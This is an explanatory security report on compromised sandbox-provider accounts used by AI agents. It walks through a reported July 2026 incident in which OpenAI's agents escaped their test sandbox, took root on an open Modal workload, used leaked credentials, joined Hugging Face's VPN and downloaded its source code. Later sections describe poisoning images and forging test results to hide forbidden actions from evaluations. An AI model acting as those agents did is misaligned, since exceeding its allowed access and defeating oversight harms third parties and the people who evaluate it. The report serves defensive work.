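# Compromised Sandbox Provider Accounts: Threats and Containment While the API Access Still Works

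## What is a sandbox provider account, and what does its key control?

A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine in which a program can run without touching the rest of the computer. AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose their next action, write and run a lot of code. Companies that deploy agents often rent sandboxes for this code from a sandbox provider, a company that creates, runs and deletes sandboxes on request. The provider bills the customer through an account, which also holds the customer's sandboxes, the images they start from and any stored secrets. Software uses the account by including an API key, the provider key, in each request.

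If a human attacker or an agent that has gone beyond its instructions gets hold of that key, the provider will still accept it as valid. The intruder can then use the customer's sandboxes, read what is in them and run up charges until someone revokes the key, which means disabling it before it expires. Security engineers call everything an intruder can read, change, destroy or spend with a given access its blast radius. The size of the blast radius depends largely on choices the customer made before the theft.

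### Why agents run code in rented sandboxes

Ordinary software follows paths that a programmer wrote, but an agent chooses its next command based on what it has just read. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two ways this can go wrong. The model can make a mistake, or it can follow instructions contained in a file or webpage, such as a code repository's README, which is called prompt injection. Computer security has long used sandboxes to contain untrusted programs. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains that the term usually means an environment that limits what such a program may do and which resources it can reach.

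Sandboxes differ in how strongly they isolate code from the host machine. Plain containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. gVisor, a container runtime from Google, intercepts a program's requests to the operating system before they reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel. Modal, a large provider, offers customers gVisor or a virtual machine, according to its guide *Sandboxes*. The extra isolation slows programs down. Anthropic puts the worst case for gVisor at 10 to 200 times slower, for programs that constantly open and close files.

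Many firms would rather rent all this than build it themselves, and the companies that sell agents have made renting easy. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (10 September 2026) lists nine sandbox partners and criteria for choosing between them, such as processors and memory, storage for files and secrets, price, and startup time.

Renting splits the work between several parties. OpenAI's *Architecture* places the harness, the loop that calls the model and issues its tool calls, on OpenAI's machines. The commands run in the sandbox. When the customer supplies that sandbox, the customer's own code, called the orchestrator, has to start it, reconnect it and shut it down. Daytona, another sandbox provider, describes the same arrangement for Anthropic's hosted agents, in which Anthropic runs the agent loop, the customer runs the orchestrator and Daytona supplies the containers. One job involves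 so many credentials because each party has its own accounts and keys.

### One job from start to finish

A person logs in to the provider's website, finds the provider key and gives it to the orchestrator. According to *API key*, from the sandbox provider E2B, the orchestrator reads the key from an environment variable or passes it along when creating a sandbox. Once the orchestrator has the key, no human needs to be present.

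In Daytona's sample code, the orchestrator takes a work item from Anthropic's queue and looks for a sandbox named after the session. If it finds none, it asks Daytona to create one from a saved image that already contains the right languages and packages. Creation takes a moment. At Modal, for instance, a new sandbox gets an ID first and accepts commands only after Modal has assigned it to a machine and launched the container. The orchestrator then uploads a small Python program called the runner, installs the library it needs and starts it. The runner collects the agent's tool calls, carries out each shell command or file edit inside the sandbox and posts the result back to the session. Without a hosted harness, the orchestrator itself sends each command to the sandbox and reads the output.

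The orchestrator may take a snapshot, a saved copy of the sandbox's state. E2B lets customers start new sandboxes from a snapshot, and the snapshot remains after the original sandbox is deleted.

A sandbox runs until the orchestrator or a timer deletes it. Modal's time limit is five minutes by default and 24 hours at most. E2B's *Sandbox lifecycle* lists a limit of 24 hours of continuous running on the Pro plan and one hour on the Base plan, but a customer can pause a sandbox, keep its state indefinitely and reset the time limit by resuming it. Daytona's orchestrator archives a sandbox when its session ends, and the files stay in storage for another 30 days.

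So a sandbox can remain after its job has finished. E2B's *OpenAI Agents API*, a guide to running OpenAI's agents on E2B, gives each sandbox a 30-minute timeout that restarts at every reconnection. Deleting the session at OpenAI leaves the E2B sandbox running, and the customer has to find it and kill it separately. If a session fails, the software pauses the sandbox for inspection, and it stays in the account until someone remembers to remove it. Leftover sandboxes can easily build up in normal use, which makes any that an intruder adds harder to spot.

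### The control plane and the sandbox

Customers create, list, snapshot and delete sandboxes through the provider's control plane, meaning its API and management systems. The agent's code runs inside a sandbox and isn't authorized to use the control plane, so it can't list or delete neighbouring sandboxes unless somebody has left a provider key where the code can read it.

Very little stops someone with the account's key from getting into its sandboxes. On Modal, a program with the customer's credentials can list the sandboxes, attach to one by its ID and run commands in it. Isolation keeps each sandbox's code in and other sandboxes' code out, but it doesn't block the account's own key. E2B's API index includes the following operations, nearly all of them useful to an intruder: creating and killing sandboxes, reading their logs, changing their network rules while they run, copying a running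 sandbox with its memory into several new ones, rebuilding the templates that future sandboxes start from, and deleting storage volumes.

A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it is valid for, and how long it remains valid. Which resources a key can reach depends on how the provider divides up accounts. At E2B, each key belongs to one project, which owns its keys, sandboxes, templates and billing. The limit on simultaneous sandboxes also applies to the whole project. If a customer has only one E2B project, any of its keys in effect gives access to everything the customer has there.

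### Five credentials

| Credential | Who normally holds it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Human login | An employee, at the provider's website | The console, with its keys, settings and billing |
| Provider key | The orchestrator | The account's sandboxes, images and snapshots, through the API |
| Environment key | The orchestrator, and usually the sandbox as well | The link between a sandbox and the agent service |
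| Model API key | The customer's application, sometimes the sandbox | Use of a language model at the customer's expense |
| Other downstream credentials | The sandbox, or a proxy outside it | Code hosts, databases and other services the job needs |

The provider key and the environment key are easy to confuse because both are involved in connecting sandboxes. The sandbox provider issues the provider key, while the agent service (OpenAI or Anthropic) issues the environment key, which gives no control over the provider account.

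The two agent services also give their environment keys different powers. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* says that code written by the agent can read the key, and relies on the key authorising no API action except connecting an environment. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, the holder of an Anthropic environment key can take work from the environment's queue and submit results to sessions, so a thief could presumably take jobs meant for the customer's sandboxes and send back false output. Anthropic therefore suggests a separate environment for each group of users who shouldn't have to trust one another. It also offers a per-session secret that the worker can use instead of the key. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that only a person logged in to Anthropic's console can generate the environment key, so a stolen API key can't be used to generate a new one.

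Daytona's guide says to keep Anthropic's environment key only on the orchestrator's host, but its sample code passes the key into the sandbox as an environment variable because the runner needs it there.

Anyone who has a model API key can buy model time on the customer's account, and OpenAI and Anthropic both tell customers to keep the key away from where the agent's commands run. This takes no extra work with a hosted harness, because the model calls happen elsewhere. It is harder when the whole agent program runs inside the sandbox and has to reach a model from there, and the quick solution is to copy the key into the sandbox.

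The model key and repository tokens are downstream credentials, which are secrets for other services that the work in the sandbox requires. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* shows how a repository token can leak without anyone attacking the provider. An orchestrator clones a private repository using a web address that contains the token, and Git, the version-control program, saves that address in a configuration file. The agent then runs the project's tests, which load outside packages, and any of those packages can read the token from the file. A snapshot of the sandbox also preserves the token. Storing the original in a secrets manager doesn't help once the orchestrator has copied the token into the sandbox, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out. The alternative is a credential broker, a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the secret to approved requests on their way out.

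These API keys are usually bearer tokens, meaning anyone who holds one can use it. The server checks that the key is valid and looks up what it permits, but doesn't check who sent it. A copy works as well as the original, and the owner still has the original, so nothing appears to be missing. Anthropic says it can notice odd patterns in how its own environment keys are used, but cannot tell when a key has leaked. A human login can require more, such as a code from the employee's phone, but the browser generally then receives a session token, which is also a bearer token.

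### Three depths of compromise

An intruder may control one sandbox, the customer's account, or the provider itself. The customer has quite different options in each case, though headlines tend not to distinguish between the three.

**Control of one sandbox** means being able to run commands inside it and access whatever it contains. Cloudflare calls the sandbox the smallest unit of trust, because every process in it can read the same files and credentials. Running a suspicious program as a separate Linux user doesn't isolate it in Cloudflare's sandboxes, because any process there can switch back to root, the user with full powers. A prompt-injected agent or a malicious package already has this level of control.

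**Control of the customer's account** means holding a working provider key, or a human login that can create one. An intruder with this control can reach every sandbox the key covers, including ones created later. This report focuses mainly on this case. The customer still has strong options, since the provider is honest and will revoke the key when asked.

An intruder who controls the provider itself controls its control plane and can access every customer's account. Revoking a key is then much less useful, because the intruder runs the systems that handle the request.

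An intruder who gets into a sandbox that holds the provider key can take over the whole account. In the webhook-based setup that E2B describes, the controller that creates sandboxes for new sessions is itself an E2B sandbox in the customer's account, and it needs the provider key to create them. This is a reasonable design because the agents run in other sandboxes, which receive only the restricted key, but anyone who got into the controller would have the provider key.

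In a sandbox escape, by contrast, code gets out through a flaw in the isolation, perhaps in a shared kernel or in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and reaches the provider's host machine, where other customers' sandboxes may be running. The escaped code still doesn't have the provider key of the account it came from or control of the control plane, though it may be well placed to try for either. An account thief doesn't need an escape, because the control plane opens the account's sandboxes on request.

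The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how escaping a sandbox and controlling one both differ from holding the provider key. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of OpenAI's own test sandbox. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*, citing Hugging Face's account, reports that they then took over a public code-evaluation sandbox on another provider's infrastructure, ran commands there as root and used it as the base for their whole campaign. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed other third-party environments. The agents escaped from OpenAI's sandbox and then gained control of one that somebody else rented. Running as root in that sandbox requires neither the provider key nor any control over the provider.

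### A firm with 400 sandboxes

Take an invented firm that runs 400 sandboxes at once, in 20 projects of 20. Each sandbox lives for 30 minutes, and then the orchestrator replaces it. Every project has one model key and one repository token, and the orchestrator copies both into each of the project's sandboxes. A single provider key covers the whole account. It has no expiry date and may perform every operation. The provider allows the account 1,000 sandboxes at a time. Someone steals the provider key, and the firm notices after 48 hours. (These projects are the firm's own way of dividing its work. At E2B, where each key belongs to one project, the firm would be running all 400 sandboxes inside a single E2B project.)

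The firm uses 800 sandboxes an hour, or about 38,400 between the theft and its discovery. Its sandboxes contain 40 different secrets (20 model keys and 20 repository tokens), with 800 copies in total at any moment.

Suppose first that the intruder has only one sandbox. The intruder can reach that sandbox's files and two secrets. The sandbox is gone within half an hour, but a copy of the secrets sent out before then still works, because the orchestrator has put the same pair into 19 other sandboxes and will put them into the replacements.

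An intruder with the provider key can access all 40 secrets. Replacing the sandboxes every 30 minutes offers no protection, because the key opens the new ones too. The account limit also allows 600 sandboxes beyond the firm's own 400, so an intruder could run that many at the firm's expense without displacing any legitimate jobs.

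## How do outsiders come to control an account that still works?

Most ways to get a provider key start with the customer rather than an attack on the sandbox provider. Someone at the customer accidentally publishes the key, installs a package that steals it, or loses control of a staff login. An outsider may not need a key if the customer has a public application that runs code for anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used both published credentials and an open application against other people's services, and the two gave them quite different kinds of control.

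### Keys published by mistake

In a typical accident, a developer pastes a key into a source file to test something, then commits the file to a public repository. Deleting the line afterwards doesn't help much, because Git keeps earlier versions of the file, and anyone who copied the repository in the meantime has the key too. Keys also end up in places that few people think to check, such as logs, container images and datasets.

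GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public commits on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in commits from 2025, up 34% from 2024. The 2021 figure was 11 million. The 2025 total includes every string the scanner detected as a secret, whether or not it would have granted access to anything. Commits written with AI assistance leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate.

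*Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) gives a further breakdown from the same report. Leaked secrets for AI services rose 81% in a year to 1,275,105, and credentials for the infrastructure around language models leaked five times faster than those for the main model companies. Sandbox provider keys presumably count as infrastructure, but the headline figures don't list them separately, so customers can't use these figures to find out how many sandbox keys have leaked.

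Truffle Security, which also looks for leaked secrets, searched 7.6 petabytes of public training data on Hugging Face. According to Cankurt, it found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. This count is smaller than GitGuardian's but more worrying in one respect, because it includes only credentials that still worked.

Leaked keys tend to keep working for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested a set of credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. A year earlier the share had been nearly 70%. So fewer than one in ten of the keys that still worked in January 2025 stopped working over the following year. Owners who haven't replaced a leaked key after two or three years seem unlikely to do so soon.

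The 64% applies only to secrets leaked in 2022 that worked when GitGuardian first checked them, although a heading in the company's full report applies it to secrets leaked that year generally. Keys revoked before that check aren't in the sample, so the share of all leaked secrets that still work after four years must be lower, perhaps much lower.

Even so, many leaked keys understandably stay valid, because a leak doesn't disrupt the owner's programs but replacing the key can. The owner has to find every program that uses the old key, and any program they miss stops working. In the invented firm with 400 sandboxes, the orchestrator runs everything on one key with no expiry date, so even a careful engineer might put off changing it until somebody can prove that it leaked.

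### Packages that collect keys

Malware can also take keys that nobody has published. In August 2025 an attacker released malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation with the permissions of the user installing it. The script in the malicious Nx versions searched the machine for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys (which open remote servers), environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found an AI coding assistant installed, it prompted the assistant to help with the search. It then uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

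The malicious versions were available for only a few hours. But the script posted what it stole in public repositories, so anyone who found one could read the keys, including people with no connection to the attacker.

The Nx attacker also started with a working credential, the token that the project's maintainers used to publish packages to npm. A flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows had exposed it. On npm, a release made with that token looked like any other release from the maintainers.

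A package like this would steal different credentials from a sandbox customer depending on where it runs. In a sandbox, it finds whatever downstream credentials the orchestrator has copied there. On the orchestrator's host, it finds the provider key, quite possibly in an environment variable. The laptop of the developer who maintains the orchestrator and the build server that tests it may well hold copies of the key too. Strong isolation around the agents doesn't protect these machines, because they sit outside the sandboxes and install packages of their own.

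### A staff login

An attacker who takes over an employee's login to the provider's website can create a new API key there instead of having to find an existing one. A fake login page can capture the employee's password and one-time code and pass them to the real site. Malware on the employee's computer can copy the session token from the browser, which lets the attacker in without either. Many companies also use an identity provider, a central service where staff log in once for all their tools, and an attacker who controls an employee's account there can often open the sandbox provider's console.

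A login is usually more useful to an attacker than an API key, because the attacker can log in and create a new key while leaving the existing ones alone. Replacing the orchestrator's key then doesn't remove the attacker's access.

The July attack came close to this route. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, includes a timeline in which the agents find an access token for Hugging Face's identity provider among that company's production secrets. The timeline records the token as something to use later and lists no staff login taken over with it. The agents did obtain working tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public information, reports that they searched the company's Slack for information about their evaluation.

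### An application that runs code for anyone

Some services, such as coding exercises and automatic graders for AI tests, accept a program over the internet, run it in a sandbox and send back the output. The service uses the customer's sandbox provider account for every request. If it doesn't check who sent the request, a stranger can run code in the customer's sandboxes without seeing the provider key.

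The harm depends on what the service lets a stranger use. If it starts a fresh sandbox for each submission, puts no secrets in it, blocks internet access and deletes it after ten seconds, the stranger gets little more than a small amount of free computing. If the sandbox stays up and can reach the internet, the stranger has a small server that somebody else pays for. The worst design would forward any request to the provider's API and would be almost as useful to an intruder as the key itself.

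### How the agents used a workload on Modal

In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and on the way there they used an application and several accounts whose owners had no part in the test. The times below come from OpenAI's timeline.

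| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 03:32 | Shared instructions for attacking a CyberGym application on Modal, with a "CyberGym API key" |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Ran code in that application for the first time |
| 9 July, 18:14 | Found a credential for an account at "Organization 1" |
| 9 July, 18:59 | Uploaded a first container image to that account |
| 9 July, 20:16 | Had an interactive root shell in the Modal workload |
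| 10 July, 09:41 | Shared 14 working Hugging Face user tokens |
| 11 July, 20:18 | Extracted a key to Hugging Face's VPN |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Enrolled the Modal workload in that VPN |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded Hugging Face's source code through it |

CyberGym is an earlier benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley group that developed ExploitGym, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Someone had set up a version of it on Modal. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* describes this version as a customer's own application that anyone could reach without authentication and that was designed to compile and run whatever code people submitted. At first, the agents could run a single command as root with each submission. By the evening, two of them had a shell, which let them send commands continuously and read the replies.

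Hugging Face dates the start earlier than OpenAI does. Its timeline, as cited in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the first root-level command on the outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July, about four and a half hours before the first code execution OpenAI lists. Hugging Face worked largely from logs it recovered from the sandbox itself, so its time may well be more accurate.

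The agents used the workload mainly as a relay, a machine that passes on traffic and hides its origin. According to OpenAI's report, they queried other companies' APIs from it with leaked credentials, forwarded requests through short-lived tunnels and returned the results through public paste sites. They also published files from it to public Hugging Face repositories and shared data with other agents. On 12 July they used it, with a token they had forged, to download a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's Hugging Face account.

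This workload originally had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. That changed when the agents used the VPN key to enroll the container in the company's private network, through which staff reach internal systems. Hugging Face protected its code repositories with network-level restrictions, but the enrolled container counted as part of its network, and within two hours the agents were downloading source code through it. A list of the secrets inside a sandbox, drawn up before an attack, therefore shows only the minimum an intruder could reach from it, because the intruder can bring in credentials from elsewhere.

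Still, the agents controlled only one customer's workload. None of the published reports mentions a stolen Modal provider key. OpenAI's timeline mentions a "CyberGym API key", but its name suggests that it belonged to the benchmark application. It isn't clear what the key was for, since the same report describes the application's endpoint as needing no authentication.

Modal says that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way" and that the incident affected no other customer's workloads. Modal has an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI, which had good reason to look for a flaw elsewhere, also concluded that the platform was intact, though it relied partly on Modal's confirmation. The known facts can also be explained without a deeper breach, since the customer had built the application to run strangers' code.

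Modal adds that it doesn't expose sandboxes to unauthenticated traffic by default. It tells customers with public endpoints to require authentication, accept connections only from listed IP addresses, restrict outbound connections to what the application needs, and treat all code and input from users as untrusted. The limit on outbound connections deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a code grader needs few or no connections to the wider internet, and a container that can't make them is of little use for relaying traffic even when anyone can run code in it.

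### Who had left the application open?

News reports didn't always distinguish the customer from the provider. Claims Journal's story first says the agents gained access to "a customer account" on Modal, then describes access to a sandbox. In *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, Nolan (2026) writes for Fortune that the agents breached a second technology company, then quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, on the customer's unauthenticated endpoint. Someone who read only the first paragraph of either story would think more had gone wrong at Modal than the evidence supports.

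Hugging Face corrected its description of the launchpad in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), its timeline of the attack. The version published on 27 July called the launchpad an "external sandbox hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure", wording preserved in skybrian's forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. By 3 August, when the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it described a harness "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider".

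According to the new wording, the user, not the provider, was in charge of what the agents abused. Hugging Face also said that ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved in running OpenAI's test environment. Dubach dates the correction to 30 July and reports that, according to it, an unknown third party had deployed the harness and labelled it CyberGym, and that it had an endpoint the original CyberGym doesn't provide. So the opening was apparently somebody's addition to a public benchmark, or a copy of such an addition.

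Nobody has publicly identified who was responsible for the application. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed source who tied it to CyberGym, and Modal declined to comment on the connection. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Bloomberg that several versions of CyberGym exist and that he didn't know who was responsible for this one, but that whoever it was hadn't set it up securely.

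### The account at Organization 1

At the service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, which stores software artifacts such as packages and container images, the agents did use a valid credential for a user's account. The credential was in a public archive of a paste site, a website where people post snippets of text. OpenAI found no breach of Organization 1's own systems.

The intruders made their first upload 45 minutes after finding the credential. That is one measurement of how soon an intruder uses a leaked key, but it starts at discovery, and the credential may have been in the archive for days or years before then. OpenAI doesn't give the date of the original leak. At that speed, an owner who waits for a daily report of unusual activity can learn of the intrusion most of a day late.

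From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored API responses, more stolen credentials and attack files in the account, some related to Hugging Face and some to OpenAI's own systems. One agent added a new tag, a human-readable name that points to a particular image, to an existing repository. Others uploaded images intended for OpenAI's test system to run in place of a trusted CyberGym image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran them. OpenAI and Hugging Face both later found the account while investigating, which helped them see that they were dealing with the same incident.

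Outsiders controlled this account while it still worked, and its owner could have ended the intrusion by revoking the credential. The Modal customer had no stolen key to revoke and would have had to close the endpoint or shut down the application. Changing the Modal provider key would not have been enough, because the endpoint would have been open again once the application had the new key.

Organization 1 is a weaker guide to what an intruder might do with a sandbox provider account, because OpenAI describes the agents storing data there but not running programs. OpenAI also doesn't name the service. Swarm traces reports that the agents uploaded vulnerable images to Docker Hub, a public registry for container images. This resembles the activity at Organization 1 but doesn't establish that the two are the same.

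### Tokens for other people's Hugging Face accounts

The 14 Hugging Face tokens also gave access to working accounts. An agent found them in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that they allowed writing to the platform and posted them where other agents could get them. Presumably, each token's owner had uploaded it by mistake or someone else had copied it. Fourteen is far fewer than Truffle Security's 221,303, and there is no reason to think the agents had to search unusually hard.

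An earlier episode is more instructive about rented computing. On 26 May, in an unrelated training workload, OpenAI's agents found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens. An agent used one of them to set up a small proxy application in a Space, Hugging Face's feature for hosting a user's programs. The agents deployed it at 20:49, it responded four minutes later, and they sent a first search request through it at 20:54. A quarter of an hour later, they used a second account to launch another proxy through the first. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July attack.

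This is probably the episode in OpenAI's report that most resembles a stolen sandbox account. The agents used someone else's account to start their own program on the provider's machines and had a working relay in five minutes, whereas on Modal they took over a program that someone else had started. Swarm traces reports that agents also tried to build tools for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated programs from signing up for accounts. An agent with a leaked token doesn't need such a tool, because the token's owner has already signed up.

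### Four accounts on four services

In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services as part of the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other evaluations. The agents used one of the four as an outbound relay and staging path, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which OpenAI says played no part in compromising Hugging Face. The count leaves out the 14 user tokens because it covers only services other than Hugging Face.

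OpenAI didn't name the four services. *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, cites an unnamed person who identified Modal as one of them. Modal would most naturally match the relay, and Organization 1 the account that stored data. But OpenAI said the models had entered all four accounts with exposed credentials, and the application on Modal didn't require any. Perhaps OpenAI counted the CyberGym API key as an exposed credential, or used "account" loosely in an early update. The source may also have been wrong, and the relay may have been a different account. If Modal was one of the four, then at least one of the "accounts" was a workload that the agents controlled without controlling the account it ran in.

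## What can someone do with a working provider account?

Someone with a working provider key can do anything the customer's orchestrator can do, and much that it probably never does. The provider documents and accepts all of these requests. How an intruder would misuse them is mostly inference from that documentation, though a few of the same actions occurred in the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents used an application on Modal as a relay.

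### Getting into the sandboxes

An intruder who has just found a key doesn't know what is in the account, so the first request will probably be for a list of its sandboxes. E2B's *List sandboxes (v2)* returns up to 100 running and paused sandboxes per request, so four requests would cover the invented firm's 400. Each entry includes the sandbox's template, start and expiry times, storage volume names and any labels the customer added.

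Tags make the valuable sandboxes easy to find. An example in *Tags*, a guide from the web-hosting and sandbox provider Vercel, selects the sandboxes tagged "production". Customers can change tags at any time, so an intruder using their account could also give a new sandbox the same tags as the legitimate ones.

Running a command on E2B takes two more requests. Every sandbox contains a controller, a program that runs commands and handles files on request. By default, the controller requires an access token, which keeps out people who know only the sandbox's ID, according to E2B's *Secured access*. Someone with the provider key can get the token, because E2B's *Connect to sandbox* describes a request that takes the key and a sandbox ID and returns the token.

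The connect request also resumes a paused sandbox and, by default, restores its memory. If someone paused a sandbox after a failed session and forgot about it, an intruder may still find the repository, unfinished work and an unrevoked token there.

Once inside, the intruder can read whatever the agent could read. E2B's *Get the environment variables* documents a request that returns the sandbox's environment variables, where customers often put secrets, so the intruder can get those without running a command. If the whole agent program runs in the sandbox, its instructions and conversation are probably there too. If the harness is hosted outside the sandbox, the intruder sees the commands and files but not necessarily the full conversation.

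### Copying and overwriting

An intruder who searches a sandbox while an agent is using it risks disturbing the job. The intruder can avoid most of that risk by taking a snapshot, starting a new sandbox from it, and searching the copy. On E2B, a snapshot captures both files and memory, and the original sandbox resumes after a brief pause. The memory may contain secrets that a program loaded but that were never in a file. Vercel's snapshot request is more conspicuous because it stops the running session after copying the files.

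These copies can last much longer than the sandboxes they came from. By default, Vercel keeps a deleted sandbox's snapshots until they expire or the customer deletes them, and it charges for the storage. Modal lets customers save some snapshots with no expiry date and start new sandboxes from filesystem snapshots. The invented firm replaces its sandboxes every 30 minutes, but that wouldn't remove a copy an intruder had already made.

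An intruder can overwrite files just as easily, because E2B's upload request replaces any existing file at the same path. E2B customers can attach one storage volume to several sandboxes, for instance to share downloaded packages, and an intruder who changes a file on that volume changes it for every sandbox that uses it.

### Changing the image

An image change affects sandboxes created afterward. E2B calls its images templates and lets customers give each build of a template one or more tags, such as "production". When the orchestrator requests the production version, it gets whichever build has that tag. According to E2B's *Template tags & versioning*, customers can assign a tag to a different build without rebuilding anything, which is convenient for releasing a tested version. If the orchestrator doesn't specify a tag, E2B uses "default".

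An intruder could build a modified template and then use E2B's *Assign tags* request, which needs only the provider key, to move the existing tag to that build. The orchestrator's next request would be unchanged but would start the intruder's version. Requesting a build by its unique ID prevents this substitution. The intruder could still delete the template, but jobs would then fail visibly instead of running on a bad image.

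### Secrets and open ports

Some providers store a customer's secrets and run the credential broker that adds them to outgoing requests. E2B offers this feature in private beta. Its *Overview* of the feature says the API never returns a secret's value, but an intruder can list the names, and a network rule determines which host receives the value. The example rule in *Injecting secrets into requests* sends a payment company's key to that company's API. An intruder could presumably write a rule that sends the key to their own server, make one request and read the key there. E2B doesn't describe this attack and may have checks that would stop it, but it does tell customers to choose trusted hosts because the hosts receive the credential.

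An intruder can also use a secret without learning it. If a sandbox has a rule for GitHub, anyone who can run commands in the sandbox can send requests to GitHub, and the proxy will add the token. Vercel says a compromised agent has nothing to steal when the credentials exist only outside the virtual machine, which is correct only in the sense that the agent can't copy them.

Opening a port makes a program in the sandbox reachable from the internet. An earlier version of E2B's *Connect to sandbox* shows customers how to form the sandbox's web address from the port number and the sandbox ID. An intruder who runs a web server at such an address can host a fake login page or collect stolen files under the provider's domain.

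Customers often let people preview a web page that an agent is building, which creates a separate risk. Cloudflare warns that if the customer's application serves the page under its own hostname, the page can use the visitor's cookies for that application and call its APIs. An intruder who altered the page could then act as whoever opened it. Cloudflare recommends using a separate domain for previews.

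### Deleting without a delete request

A storage volume is probably the worst thing for an intruder to delete on E2B, because it may contain the only copy of something. An intruder can also destroy work without sending a delete request, so an alarm that counts those requests would miss it. E2B's timeout request overwrites the time a sandbox has left, so a very short value can end a job early. Blaxel, another sandbox provider, lets customers restore a sandbox to an old snapshot. The sandbox keeps its name, web addresses and configuration, but loses every file and running process added since the snapshot.

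### Five kinds of harm

| Harm | How a key holder does it | Effect on the sandbox bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code, prompts and secrets | Connects to sandboxes or copies them | Almost none |
| Altering work | Overwrites files or moves an image tag | Almost none |
| Running up costs | Starts extra sandboxes and keeps snapshots | Rises |
| Deleting | Ends sandboxes, removes volumes or restores old snapshots | Falls, if anything |
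| Attacking others | Sends traffic from a sandbox | Small |

An intruder can use the account to attack other people from a computer and internet address that lead investigators to the customer first. Network restrictions don't help much if the key can remove them. E2B's request for updating a running sandbox's network replaces the existing outbound rules and clears any field left out. If a customer has limited an agent to one package registry, a single request could remove that limit.

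### False test results

I think altered work deserves the most attention of the five harms, because the customer may keep relying on it long after the intruder has gone.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug and the orchestrator then runs the project's tests in the sandbox. The orchestrator reads the printed output and the exit code, which is zero when the program reports success. An intruder can replace the test program with a short script that prints a plausible report and exits with zero. The provider then accurately returns what the script produced. The intruder could instead delete the one test that fails, or leave the tests alone and change the code after the tests finish.

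A hostile program in one sandbox could do much of this as well. The usual remedy is to rerun the tests in a fresh sandbox, which works if the hostile program was only in the old one. But someone with the provider key can get into the fresh sandbox too, so a useful second check has to run somewhere the key doesn't give access to.

### Poisoned images and returned files

An intruder who forges results one sandbox at a time has to catch each job before it ends. They can avoid this by putting the modified test program in the image, so that every later sandbox starts with it. At the firm with 400 sandboxes, if the orchestrator requests its image by a movable tag, the whole fleet would be running the intruder's version within 30 minutes. Revoking the provider key wouldn't fix this, because the orchestrator would use its new key to start 800 more sandboxes an hour from the same poisoned image.

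The agents took a step toward this in July by uploading substitute CyberGym images. No workload is known to have run them, so the uploads don't show what happens when a substitution succeeds.

The orchestrator may also trust files that come back from a sandbox. Suppose the agent's bug fix passes its tests, and the intruder then adds a line that sends customer data to an outside server. The orchestrator collects the patch and submits it to the firm's repository with its own token. A human reviewer might spot the extra line in a short patch, but would be much less likely to find it in a compiled program. If the orchestrator gives the returned text to another agent, the intruder can attempt prompt injection by adding instructions to it.

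Cloudflare says results, files and web responses from a sandbox need the same checks as user input before an application stores, displays or acts on them. That is good advice, but a format check can't show whether a test really passed.

### What this does to evaluations

An agent evaluation usually gives the agent a set of tasks in sandboxes and counts how many it completes. If an agent completes 200 of 500 tasks and an intruder changes ten of the failures to passes, the score rises from 40% to 42%. The standard error of a 40% score on 500 independent tasks is about 2.2 percentage points, so the change would look like ordinary variation.

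Safety evaluations can be more vulnerable to tampering because they often look for rare events. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in five of 500 runs, an intruder can hide every attempt by altering only those five records.

Singh and colleagues call this kind of result false assurance, meaning that altered evidence makes a claim look better supported than it is. In their scheme, a claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs:

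strength of the claim = the lowest grade among its necessary pieces of evidence

If a reviewer rates a claim by the weaker of its test results and activity logs, an intruder who forges strong test results can make a weak claim look strong only if the logs are already strong. But if the customer keeps the results and the logs in the same account, the intruder can alter both.

The definition covers only evidence that makes a claim look stronger. An intruder could also make a good agent fail, perhaps to delay its release or hide the value of a security fix.

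### What it does to training

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent tries a task, the tests run, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that passed. Whoever controls the test results can therefore influence what the agent learns.

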